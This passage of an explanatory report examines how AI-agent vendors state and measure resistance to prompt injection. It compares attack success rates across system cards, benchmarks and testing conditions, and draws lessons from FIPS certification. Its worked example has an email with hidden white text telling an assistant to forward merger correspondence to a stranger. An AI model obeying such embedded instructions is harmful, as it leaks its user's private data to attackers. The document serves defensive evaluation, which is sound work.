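# How to state security claims for AI agents so that buyers can compare them

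## What an agent security claim is, and what makes it testable

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside content and take actions for a user. Companies sell agents that browse the web, write and run code, operate a desktop computer or work through a person's email. Because an agent reads text written by strangers and acts with its user's permissions, a stranger can sometimes write text that steers its actions. Vendors publish claims about how well their agents resist such attacks, and buyers have to decide how much to trust those claims.

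A security claim is a statement that a named product resists named attackers to a stated degree under stated conditions. Engineers apply a similar standard in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that software is fit for its job. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010) defines a claim as a statement that a reader can evaluate for truth and that an argument connects to objective evidence. Much of the marketing for agents meets neither definition, and the published figures that come closer are not comparable across vendors.

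### A hostile message in the inbox

An email assistant might be able to read its user's inbox, search old messages and send new ones. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to find recent messages about a merger and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it sends the merger correspondence to the stranger while still giving the user the summary.

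This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email or tool result. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious text in. The indirect form requires much less of an attacker. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told the US standards agency NIST in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that the attacker needs no access to the target's systems, only a way to put a document or an email in front of the agent. Good results against direct injection are also a poor guide to how well an agent resists the indirect form. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models found few failures against direct injection and more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests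 Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The theft is possible because the email assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Security practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, uses an email attack much like this one to show that removing any one of the three properties stops the attack. For example, an assistant that may write only to approved recipients cannot forward the merger file to a stranger. But this restriction also makes the assistant less useful, so vendors keep looking for ways to leave all three properties in place.

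Current models cannot reliably treat the user's request as an instruction and the stranger's message only as data, which would be the obvious remedy. The assistant's software joins the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence, and the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the whole sequence. "There is only ever 'next token'", David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

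In SQL injection, an older attack than prompt injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input goes in. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes. Developers can wrap emails in delimiters, label them as untrusted or train the model to give them less weight. These measures make the model more likely to keep instructions separate from data, but they don't enforce the separation. An attacker can run an optimiser until it finds wording that gets through, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats this weakness as decisive.

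*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof leaves room for controls outside the model, but any claim that a model of the present design is itself immune to prompt injection is false. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable to some of them. A vendor can honestly claim only a degree of resistance, and stating that degree requires some vocabulary.

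### The terms of a test

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much effort they may spend. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who wants confidential messages, can send the user mail, cannot see the assistant's instructions or settings, and gives up after ten tries. Security claims often lack a threat model. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* (2026), an audit of schemes that derive encryption keys from biological data, examined 24 security claims and found none fully supported. One recurring reason was a missing threat model.

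The surface is the kind of setting where the agent works and encounters hostile content, such as browsing, coding, computer use or connected apps. A scenario is one test case: a user task, an environment and a harmful action that the attacker tries to cause. For example, the task is the morning summary, the environment is the inbox containing the stranger's message, and the harmful action is forwarding the merger file. An attempt is a single attack on a scenario. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded.

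The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack succeeds, and testers must state which they are reporting. The two rates can differ widely. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Testers also report ASR at k, the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the ASR for Opus 5 was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at fifteen.

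An attack success rate also depends on whether the attacks adapt and which safeguards are on. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written beforehand, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to how the tested system behaves. Safeguards are protections that vendors add outside the model, such as classifiers that scan tool results or block dangerous actions. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against the model alone and none succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. A buyer whose staff will run the product without those safeguards should look at the 3.70% figure.

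### Why a claim must be open to refutation

Suppose the email assistant's vendor advertises "industry-leading protection against prompt injection". The vendor hasn't said which attackers or attack surfaces the claim covers, which rival products it was compared with, or how protection was measured, so nothing that happens to the product could prove the claim wrong. If a researcher stole the merger file, the vendor could reply that other assistants leak more or that the attack was unusual.

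Cormac Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a breach can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Security concerns the future, and a system that has gone years without incident may still contain a flaw that nobody has found. Nobody can therefore refute a claim of the form "without this measure you are not secure", because doing so would require showing that a system without the measure is secure. A firm that sells a filter for agents can insist that every agent needs one to be secure, and no evidence could refute it.

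Weaker wording does not by itself make a claim testable. Even if customers with the filter suffer as many thefts as customers without it, the firm can still say that the filter "improves security". Herley lists explanations a firm could give: the measure may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats on a ship that has not sunk; attackers may have found an easier route for now; or the attack may be so rare that only a study of millions of users would detect a difference.

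Claims of sufficiency, by contrast, can be refuted. A single successful theft disproves "This measure is enough to prevent the theft." For an email assistant, however, such an unlimited promise is almost certainly false. Herley's partial remedy for claims that a measure improves security is to state the conditions under which it should make an observable difference, so that finding no difference counts against the claim. These conditions must be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a vendor can always say that the attacker was more motivated, or less, than the claim supposed.

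Applied to the assistant, the remedy yields a sentence like this invented one:

> An attacker who can email the user but cannot see the assistant's instructions makes ten attempts on each of these 100 published scenarios. With default safeguards on, version 3.2 of the assistant forwards private mail to an outsider in at most 2 of the 100 scenarios.

Anyone with the scenarios, the product and a competent attacker can check this claim. A security claim's refutation condition is the observation, named in advance, that would show it to be false. Here, that is a repeat of the test in which the attacker succeeds in three or more scenarios. A model's output varies from run to run, so a careful vendor allows for chance when setting the threshold. The claim avoids Herley's asymmetry because it covers a test that ends, rather than an endless future and an unlimited attacker. After the thousandth attempt,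 the tester has observed whether the product resists attack to the stated degree.

Bounding a claim makes it testable, but Herley also saw that passing the test may not mean users are safer. If we define a secure password as one that withstands many guesses, we can prove that longer passwords are more secure without learning whether their owners suffer fewer break-ins. A bounded claim about an agent leaves the same gap, because the test can be harder or easier than the attacks users face. Anthropic calls its own threat model deliberately permissive, since its attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios, while a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each try. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a test built from crude "ignore your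 instructions" messages would make the product look safer than it is. With a bounded claim, the buyer knows which attacker was assumed but still has to judge whether that attacker is the one to worry about.

The claims made about Opus 5 show why bounds matter. At its release, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's own figures support this on some surfaces and contradict it on others. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, attackers succeeded in 0.54% of computer-use attempts against Opus 5 and 2.25% against Claude Sonnet 5. In the browser, the rates were 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 also did slightly better in coding. A buyer who relied on the remark to choose a browsing agent would have picked the weaker of the two models for that use, although neither failed any browser scenario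 with the strongest safeguards on.

Counterexamples can also improve refutable claims. The philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos argued that theories, and even theorems, develop through counterexamples, and *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should too. If someone breaks the email assistant within the stated bounds, the vendor must repair the product or weaken the claim. If the attack instead comes through a calendar invitation, which the claim never covered, the vendor knows to add calendar invitations to the next test.

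### What buyers cannot see

Vendors have had little commercial reason to write such sentences. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) explains why, using the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

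Email assistants can present buyers with the same problem as the cars. Suppose one vendor has spent heavily on safeguards and adaptive testing and another has not, but both advertise industry-leading protection. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so the careful vendor cannot charge more for better security and has reason to stop paying for it. A refutable claim helps buyers distinguish them because a vendor with a weak product risks having the claim disproved. Outside evaluation might also help, though Anderson distrusted it when the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, because he had seen vendors shop around for the most lenient laboratory.

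Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects to the analogy because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers, which makes theirs a "market for silver bullets". Both descriptions seem partly right for agents. A vendor has test results that buyers have not seen, but no vendor knows how its product will fare against an attack that nobody has invented yet. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for testable claims, since a vendor who has to state and defend a figure must first find out what it is.

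### Rates, guarantees and processes

Vendors' statements about agent security come in three kinds, and a buyer who mistakes one for another will expect the wrong thing from it.

A measured rate is how often attacks succeeded in a test. Anthropic's browser result for Opus 5 is an example, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, ten attempts on each, and the strongest safeguards on. It measures how one configuration fared against one set of attackers, and buyers can compare it with the result for any product that has faced the same test. It does not cover other attacks, other surfaces or next month's version. People tend to leave out these limits when they repeat the result. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, although the model without safeguards had failed in 11 of the same 129 scenarios.

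A guarantee from design rests on how the system works. CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in a stranger's email cannot add a forwarding step. Such a guarantee covers every attempt, which a measured rate cannot do, but it holds only while its assumptions hold and only for the harms it addresses. *The HACMS program* (2017) reports that random testing found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. The bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. In the parts that the proof did cover, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no errors of the kind common in other compilers. Even if the email assistant were guaranteed not to obey strangers, its summary could still repeat a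 false bank account number from a fraudulent invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that, in general, hostile data can corrupt an agent's work even when the agent follows no hostile instruction.

A statement about process describes what the vendor does, such as "we red-team every release", which means the vendor attacks its own product to find weaknesses. OpenAI made this kind of statement about the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, saying that it had been "continuously building and hardening defenses" and had shipped an update after discovering a new class of attacks. An auditor could check such a statement against the vendor's records, so it can be refutable. It also bears on how the vendor is likely to respond to an unfamiliar attack, which the other two kinds of statement leave out. But it contains no information about how often attacks succeed. The vendor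 of the email assistant could red-team every release, see the merger file leak each time, and ship the product anyway, and the statement would still be true.

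## What vendors and researchers publish now

Developers publish most of their attack success rates in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. In June 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the prompt-injection disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two matched. Some of the comparison is now out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to report results on the same outside benchmark, but their cards give different rates for the same model on what looks like the same test.

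### Four disclosures in June 2026

Anthropic disclosed the most. Its 244-page card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. The card drew attention for its finding that 31.5% of attempted attacks on the model succeeded in a browser with no safeguards on.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one figure for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link an agent to apps such as email and calendars. Google claimed that Gemini 3 resisted injection better than earlier models but published no rate. Meta had no card for a closed model, and its figures were for LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails developers can put around a model. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, two of these guardrails together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

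Anthropic's 31.5%, OpenAI's 0.963 and Meta's 1.75% are not directly comparable, even after OpenAI's score is converted to a failure rate of 3.7% so that lower is better for all three. OpenAI's figure comes from known attacks on connectors, Anthropic's comes from professional red-teamers attacking a browser agent, and Meta's measures the guardrails more than any model. VentureBeat called Anthropic's figure "the one solid piece of ground" in the comparison because a buyer could at least find out what it measured. That is a fair judgement of the disclosure, but it does not show whether Anthropic's browser agent was safer than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had published no browser figure.

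How secure a product looks can depend entirely on which surface is tested. VentureBeat reported that in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If Anthropic had published only the coding result, its claim would have been accurate but would have omitted the much higher desktop rates.

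### What has changed since

The table below lists the newer disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI beside VentureBeat's June entries for Google and Meta. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark appears in the first two columns.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 (June) | Meta, LlamaFirewall (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surface** | Coding, tool use, computer use, browser | IPI: coding, tool use and computer use. Own test: third-party content in general | No published rate | AgentDojo's agent tasks |
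| **Attacker** | IPI: attacks from public contests. Coding and computer use: Shade, an automated attacker. Browser: professional red-teamers | IPI: attacks from public contests. Own test: GPT-Red, an automated attacker | None named | The public benchmark's attacks |
| **Unit** | ASR per attempt and per scenario; IPI: ASR at 1, 10 and 15 | Own test: share of attacks resisted. IPI: ASR at 1, 10 and 15 | None | ASR |
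| **Safeguards** | IPI: injection safeguards off. Other tests: both off and on | IPI: on for Astra. Own test: not stated | Not applicable | Off and on |
| **Attempts per scenario** | IPI: up to 15. Coding and computer use: 200. Browser: 10 | IPI: up to 15. Own test: average over single queries | Not applicable | One overall score |
| **Outside testers** | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | No injection bounty found | No injection bounty found |

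OpenAI has changed its reporting most. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaces the connectors score with two kinds of test. In the first, the injections come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red works much like a human red-teamer, sending a prompt, observing the target's response and trying again. In the second, Gray Swan runs its IPI benchmark. The card's text gives one combined rate for the benchmark's three surfaces, so a buyer who wants only a coding agent cannot get the rate for coding alone.

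Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 breaks down its results on the indirect prompt injection benchmark by type of use. The breakdown matters because the overall attack success rate was 1.0% at 15 attempts, but the rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

Anthropic's newer figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the behavior of an older model. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When a classifier detects a request that touches on hacking or biology, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1, as it would for a customer. On the IPI benchmark, this happened in 23% of runs and made almost no difference to the result. In the coding test with the Shade attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attackers succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts listed under Fable 5.1, but none of the 369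 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack. The 9.26% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a customer would experience, but a very poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

Anthropic, a competitor, has published IPI benchmark rates for some of Google's and Meta's models. Its July card for Claude Opus 5 reports 16.5% at 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result for any model outside Anthropic's own family. The Fable 5.1 card gives 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on an enlarged version of the benchmark and ranks it strongest among rival models. OpenAI reports a lower rate, 8.5%, for GPT-6 Astra on nearly the same set of attacks, so either Anthropic's comparison omitted Astra or the two versions of the benchmark scored it differently. Both rankings depend on which models the publisher included.

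Google's own publications about its products mostly describe its security processes. For example, Google says it finds new attacks on its Workspace applications through internal and external programmes and uses them to improve its defences.

All of these disclosures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. The new system card also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card by Mowshowitz (2026). A buyer who is offered Fable 5.2 needs the figures from that section, since those for 5.1 describe a different model.

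### The several figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, shows how far apart honest figures can lie. Two companies have published rates for it, and the main ones for indirect injection are these:

| Test | Published by | Attacks | What the rate counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect-injection test | OpenAI | Written by GPT-Red | Average over single queries | 3.77% (published as 96.23% defender success) |
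| IPI benchmark, first version | Anthropic | 1,130 | One attempt | 3.1% |
| IPI benchmark, first version | Anthropic | 1,130 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| IPI benchmark, enlarged version | OpenAI | 1,810 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |

A vendor that builds an email assistant on Sol could quote OpenAI's card to advertise that the underlying model "resists 96% of attacks". A competitor could cite the same card to reply that attackers get through more than a quarter of the time.

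Most of the gap between 3.77% and 20.0% comes from the number of attempts. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over single queries, while the IPI benchmark's 20.0% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of fifteen attempts worked. With one attempt, the benchmark's figure is 3.1%, close to OpenAI's.

A buyer cannot calculate one of these rates from the other. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38), but Gray Swan measured 20.0%. The measured rate is probably lower because Sol is weak in some scenarios and strong in others, so extra attempts often succeed where an earlier one already had. Only results for each scenario could confirm this, and neither company's headline rate includes them.

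It is probably a coincidence that 3.77% and 3.1% are so close, because the attacks are so different. People wrote the IPI attacks in public contests, and Gray Swan then kept those that worked well across several models. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its production models, including Sol. A model should do better against an attacker it has trained against. OpenAI allowed for this in Astra's tests of jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden help from a model) by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for its prompt-injection test, so the 3.77% may make Sol look somewhat more secure than it is.

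The 20.0% and 27.0% figures are for the same model, benchmark and number of attempts, but the sets of attacks differ. Anthropic's July figure is based on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and OpenAI's September figure is based on 1,810 attacks, including material from a further contest in April.

The settings may also have changed. Anthropic's figure comes from Sol's public endpoint, the one ordinary customers use, with whatever safeguards OpenAI was running there. OpenAI says safeguards were on for Astra but doesn't give Sol's settings.

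Results for Anthropic's own model give a rough check on which of these mattered. Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts on the first version of the benchmark and 4.8% on Anthropic's enlarged version, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Both models did worse on the enlarged version, so the added attacks were probably harder to resist. But the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled while the rate for Sol rose by about a third, so no single conversion factor can update old results. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% on the first version with Sol's 27.0% on the enlarged one would make Sol seem more than thirteen times as easy to attack. The ratio was ten on the first version, where Anthropic reported both models.

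Even the enlarged benchmark has two versions, with 1,804 attacks in one card and 1,810 in the other, and neither company explains the difference. Anthropic does explain why its own version grew. Gray Swan's contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so reusing the attacks makes those models look worse than others. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in recent contests, which let it use more of the contest material. So the set of attacks behind a published IPI result depends partly on which models the publisher chose to report.

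OpenAI's older test of known attacks on connectors gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.998 and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the test because recent models, presumably including Sol, scored too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. A model can score nearly perfectly on this test and still have a 27.0% failure rate on another. The connectors test covered one surface and used attacks that OpenAI already knew, and a developer can train against known attacks until they stop working. The IPI benchmark is also a fixed set, but its attacks come from several hundred outsiders, and it gives the attacker fifteen chances.

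OpenAI has also reported that Sol had "6x fewer failures" on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. This ratio cannot be compared with any figure in the table, because a sixfold drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and because the benchmark covers users who attack the model themselves. TechRepublic reported in August that OpenAI had added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 card, so buyers who read that card at different times may have seen different evidence.

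### Habits that hinder comparison

Sol's figures are hard to compare partly because the tests differ, which no style of reporting would change. The other causes are a few reporting habits that vendors could easily change.

OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its model resists, and near the top of such a scale large changes look small. GPT-5.5's connectors score fell from 0.998 to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 2 to 37 per thousand, about eighteenfold. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI did not present the change as a regression. The scale also makes improvements look small. Between Sol and Astra, defender success on indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, again by a factor of about eighteen. Buyers who care about break-ins will want the failure rate, which the vendor already has.

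Retiring a test is harder to object to. Anthropic announced in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it would no longer report the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark because its models had been at or near the top for several releases. OpenAI dropped the connectors test and a test of search and function-calling for the same reason. A test that every recent model passes does little to help a buyer choose between them, and both companies replaced the old tests with harder ones.

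A saturated test can still show that a new model has got worse. The fall from 0.998 to 0.963 came to light only because OpenAI was still running a test on which the previous model had scored almost perfectly. Retiring a test also stops buyers from comparing old and new models on it. A firm that uses GPT-5.5 and is considering Astra cannot compare them on connectors, because the card for Astra has no connectors score. Running the old test alongside its replacement for one more release would give buyers at least one model with results on both.

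A third habit is to test rivals' models under conditions that the tester doesn't know. In its July card, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public endpoints, "which may or may not include additional safeguards". If those endpoints had safeguards, the rivals' models had protection that Claude lacked, and Anthropic's lead was larger than it appeared. A buyer can't tell whether Sol's 20.0% was measured with or without OpenAI's safeguards, and therefore whether adding safeguards would improve on it.

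Competing models may also undergo different tests under the same heading. For the enlarged benchmark, Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, on computer use, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. If Qwen has a similar weakness, the omission makes its overall rate look better than it should. In July, Anthropic warned that the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, because contestants had developed attacks against that model. These careful notes appear in small print below a chart, and a journalist or salesperson who copies the bars will probably omit them.

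Vendors also revise figures from one card to the next, often for good reasons. In the clearest case, Anthropic reported in its July card for Claude Opus 5 that attackers succeeded in 0.39% of computer-use attempts when the model's extended reasoning was off. Gray Swan later found that those runs had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. The corrected rate was 3.57%, about nine times as high. A firm that had read the July card and turned reasoning off to save money would have accepted much more risk than it knew. Anthropic disclosed the error and its cause in the Fable 5.1 card, but a buyer looking for Opus 5's results would naturally open the Opus 5 card first.

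Other revisions are harder to explain. With reasoning on, the rate for Opus 5 in the same test fell from 0.54% to 0.18%, or from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts to about 5. The setting error does not explain that drop, but the introduction of fallback models or chance might. In the browser test, the number of environments fell from 129 to 110, and the rate for Opus 5 without safeguards fell from 3.70% to 2.09%.

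The description of the browser test also changed. In July, Anthropic called it adaptive. According to the later card, testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones, so the test was static for the newer models. In June, VentureBeat had credited Anthropic with adaptive attacks on all four surfaces, which was too generous by the later description, at least for the browser.

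OpenAI gives a general warning that the values it shows for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from what it published at launch. "GPT-5.6 Sol" may therefore refer to different versions in different cards. A date and version number beside each figure would be more useful than the warning.

### Research papers

Academic papers usually describe their methods more fully than system cards do, but the models they test are often obsolete by the time a buyer reads the paper. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) is the most useful paper for comparing vendors. It reports on the competition that led to the IPI benchmark. It was written by people from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies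 that helped to write a test will find it harder to dismiss a bad result on it. Nobody from Google co-wrote the paper, which may partly explain why Google's own documents do not use the benchmark.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues for specialised automated red-teaming and tests Gemini in scenarios where the attacker tries to extract private data, first without defences and then with them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how such a test works, with a program acting as the attacker and optimising the wording of an injection. In the Actor Critic version, an attacker-controlled model proposes an injection, and the system under attack returns a probability score that guides the next proposal.

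Google then measures how often the finished injection works across many conversation histories that the attacker has not seen. The attacker's task is harder in that a single text has to extract whatever secret a conversation contains. It is easier in that the attacker receives probability scores from the victim's assistant, which an outsider emailing a stranger would not normally get. The resulting ASR is the share of conversation histories in which the injection works, whereas the IPI benchmark's ASR is the chance of success in a scenario within a given number of attempts. An ASR of 10% would therefore mean something different to a buyer depending on which of the two it came from.

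### Who gains from high and low rates

A model vendor benefits from a low attack success rate, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. This incentive can affect its choice of comparisons even when its figures are accurate. Anthropic publishes its rivals' rates on a benchmark where its own models come first, while OpenAI compares Astra only with its own previous model when discussing the same benchmark. Vendors can also easily claim a best result. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Within seven weeks, Opus 5 was the most robust model on the IPI benchmark, and Fable 5.1 then overtook it.

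Firms that sell security testing have the opposite interest, because a high attack success rate suggests that customers need them. Gray Swan sells Shade, the automated attacker that Anthropic uses for coding and computer use. It supplied a stronger version for the Fable 5.1 card, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions were tested on the same 40 coding scenarios against the same model, Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on and no safeguards. The old version succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the new one in 19.47%. Both rates are correct, but a company selling testing has reason to quote the higher one, and a company selling Sonnet 5 has reason to quote the lower one.

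Gray Swan's incentives are more mixed than those of a firm that depends on alarming headlines, because the developers whose models it breaks are also its customers and partners. Anderson's worry about vendors who shop for a lenient laboratory applies to such a relationship. The evidence here suggests otherwise, since Anthropic published the much worse results and said it would use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from then on. It also cautioned that the attacker is stronger than any it expects its customers to meet. That may well be true, but with a 19.47% failure rate, Anthropic has an interest in buyers believing it.

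More seriously, a vendor can lose sales by being candid. As long as buyers compare only headline figures, a developer can improve its standing by testing less. Of the four developers, Anthropic published the highest prompt-injection figures in the spring of 2026, including the 31.5% for Opus 4.8. They were so high partly because the company had tested a difficult surface with skilled attackers and published results measured without safeguards. Google published no rate, so it had no bad figure for anyone to quote.

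## Naming the product, version and settings: lessons from FIPS validation

A vendor making a security claim must first say exactly which product the claim covers. "Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection" omits whether reasoning was on and which safeguards were running, and either can change the attack success rate severalfold. Makers of encryption products have worked under a stricter rule since the 1990s. Before a US federal agency can rely on a product's cryptography, the maker needs a public certificate that names the version and settings.

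The current version of the rule is FIPS 140-3, a Federal Information Processing Standard. It covers cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data, signs it and protects the keys. If an agency encrypts data with an unvalidated module, NIST regards the data as unprotected plaintext. NIST runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

### How a module earns its certificate

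The vendor starts by drawing a boundary around the module. The algorithms, the code that erases keys and the self-tests that run at start-up fall inside it. The application that calls the module falls outside, and so do the access controls, the customer's policy for managing keys and the staff who hold the operator cards. Validation examines none of these, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an article on a technical blog. (Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has a similar notion, the target of evaluation.)

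The vendor then chooses a security level. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which defines four levels in each of 11 areas. Level 1 suits ordinary software. From level 2 upwards, the hardware must resist or respond to physical tampering. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes level 4 as adding protection against environmental attacks. The same algorithm can run in a level 1 library and a level 4 device, so a higher level does not mean a stronger cipher.

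Each algorithm has its own test, in which the module receives set inputs and must return the correct outputs. Passing is required, but NIST warned in 2008 that a product does not meet the standard just because its algorithms have certificates.

An independent, government-accredited laboratory tests the whole module and sends its results to the validation programme. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the programme's reviewers raise questions, the laboratory answers them, and the programme then issues a certificate and adds it to a public database. The vendor must also supply a security policy, a public document that describes the module, how to operate it and the environments the laboratory tested it in.

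The certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, fits on one web page. The entry in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the standard, the overall level (1), the status (active), the validation's end date (November 12, 2031) and a test number for each algorithm. A caveat begins "When operated in approved mode". In this mode, the module uses only approved algorithms and only in the ways its security policy describes. The caveat also excludes any assurance about the strength of keys that the customer loads from outside.

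Customers do not always run the configuration they paid for. A sales engineer at a maker of hardware security modules told 808bits that more than 90% of customers who buy the FIPS-enabled version switch FIPS mode off. That is one salesperson's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, most of those customers bought a product whose certificate doesn't cover the settings they use. Similarly, if a company buys an agent for its tested safeguards and then disables them because they interrupt too much work, the test results don't apply to the agent as the company runs it.

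### "Validated" and "compliant"

A vendor may call a product "FIPS validated" only if an accredited laboratory has tested it and the programme has issued a certificate number. The similar phrase "FIPS compliant" means that the vendor believes the product meets the requirements but has not put it through validation.

Under a separate NIST rule, the vendor of a product that contains somebody else's validated module may use the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but may not call the product itself validated. The module's validation gives no assurance that the product uses it correctly.

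Some vendors can also point to NIST's list of implementations under test. A listing there means only that a laboratory has the module. NIST has no detailed information about the module at that stage and doesn't know when the laboratory will submit its report.

NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter. The letter should state that the product is a validated module or contains one, confirm that this module provides all the cryptography in the product, and give the module's certificate number. The buyer then compares the letter with the certificate's public entry, including the version and operating environment. If the two don't match, the vendor is not offering a validated solution.

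Sellers of agents need the same distinction. An email assistant "built on Claude Opus 4.8" contains an embedded model, but nobody has tested the assistant's own prompt, tools and permissions. If its vendor advertises Anthropic's attack success rates as its own, it is making the kind of claim NIST forbids for a product with an embedded module. A vendor that has run no tests of its own can honestly say which model it uses and cite the developer's figures as the developer's.

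### When a certificate no longer fits

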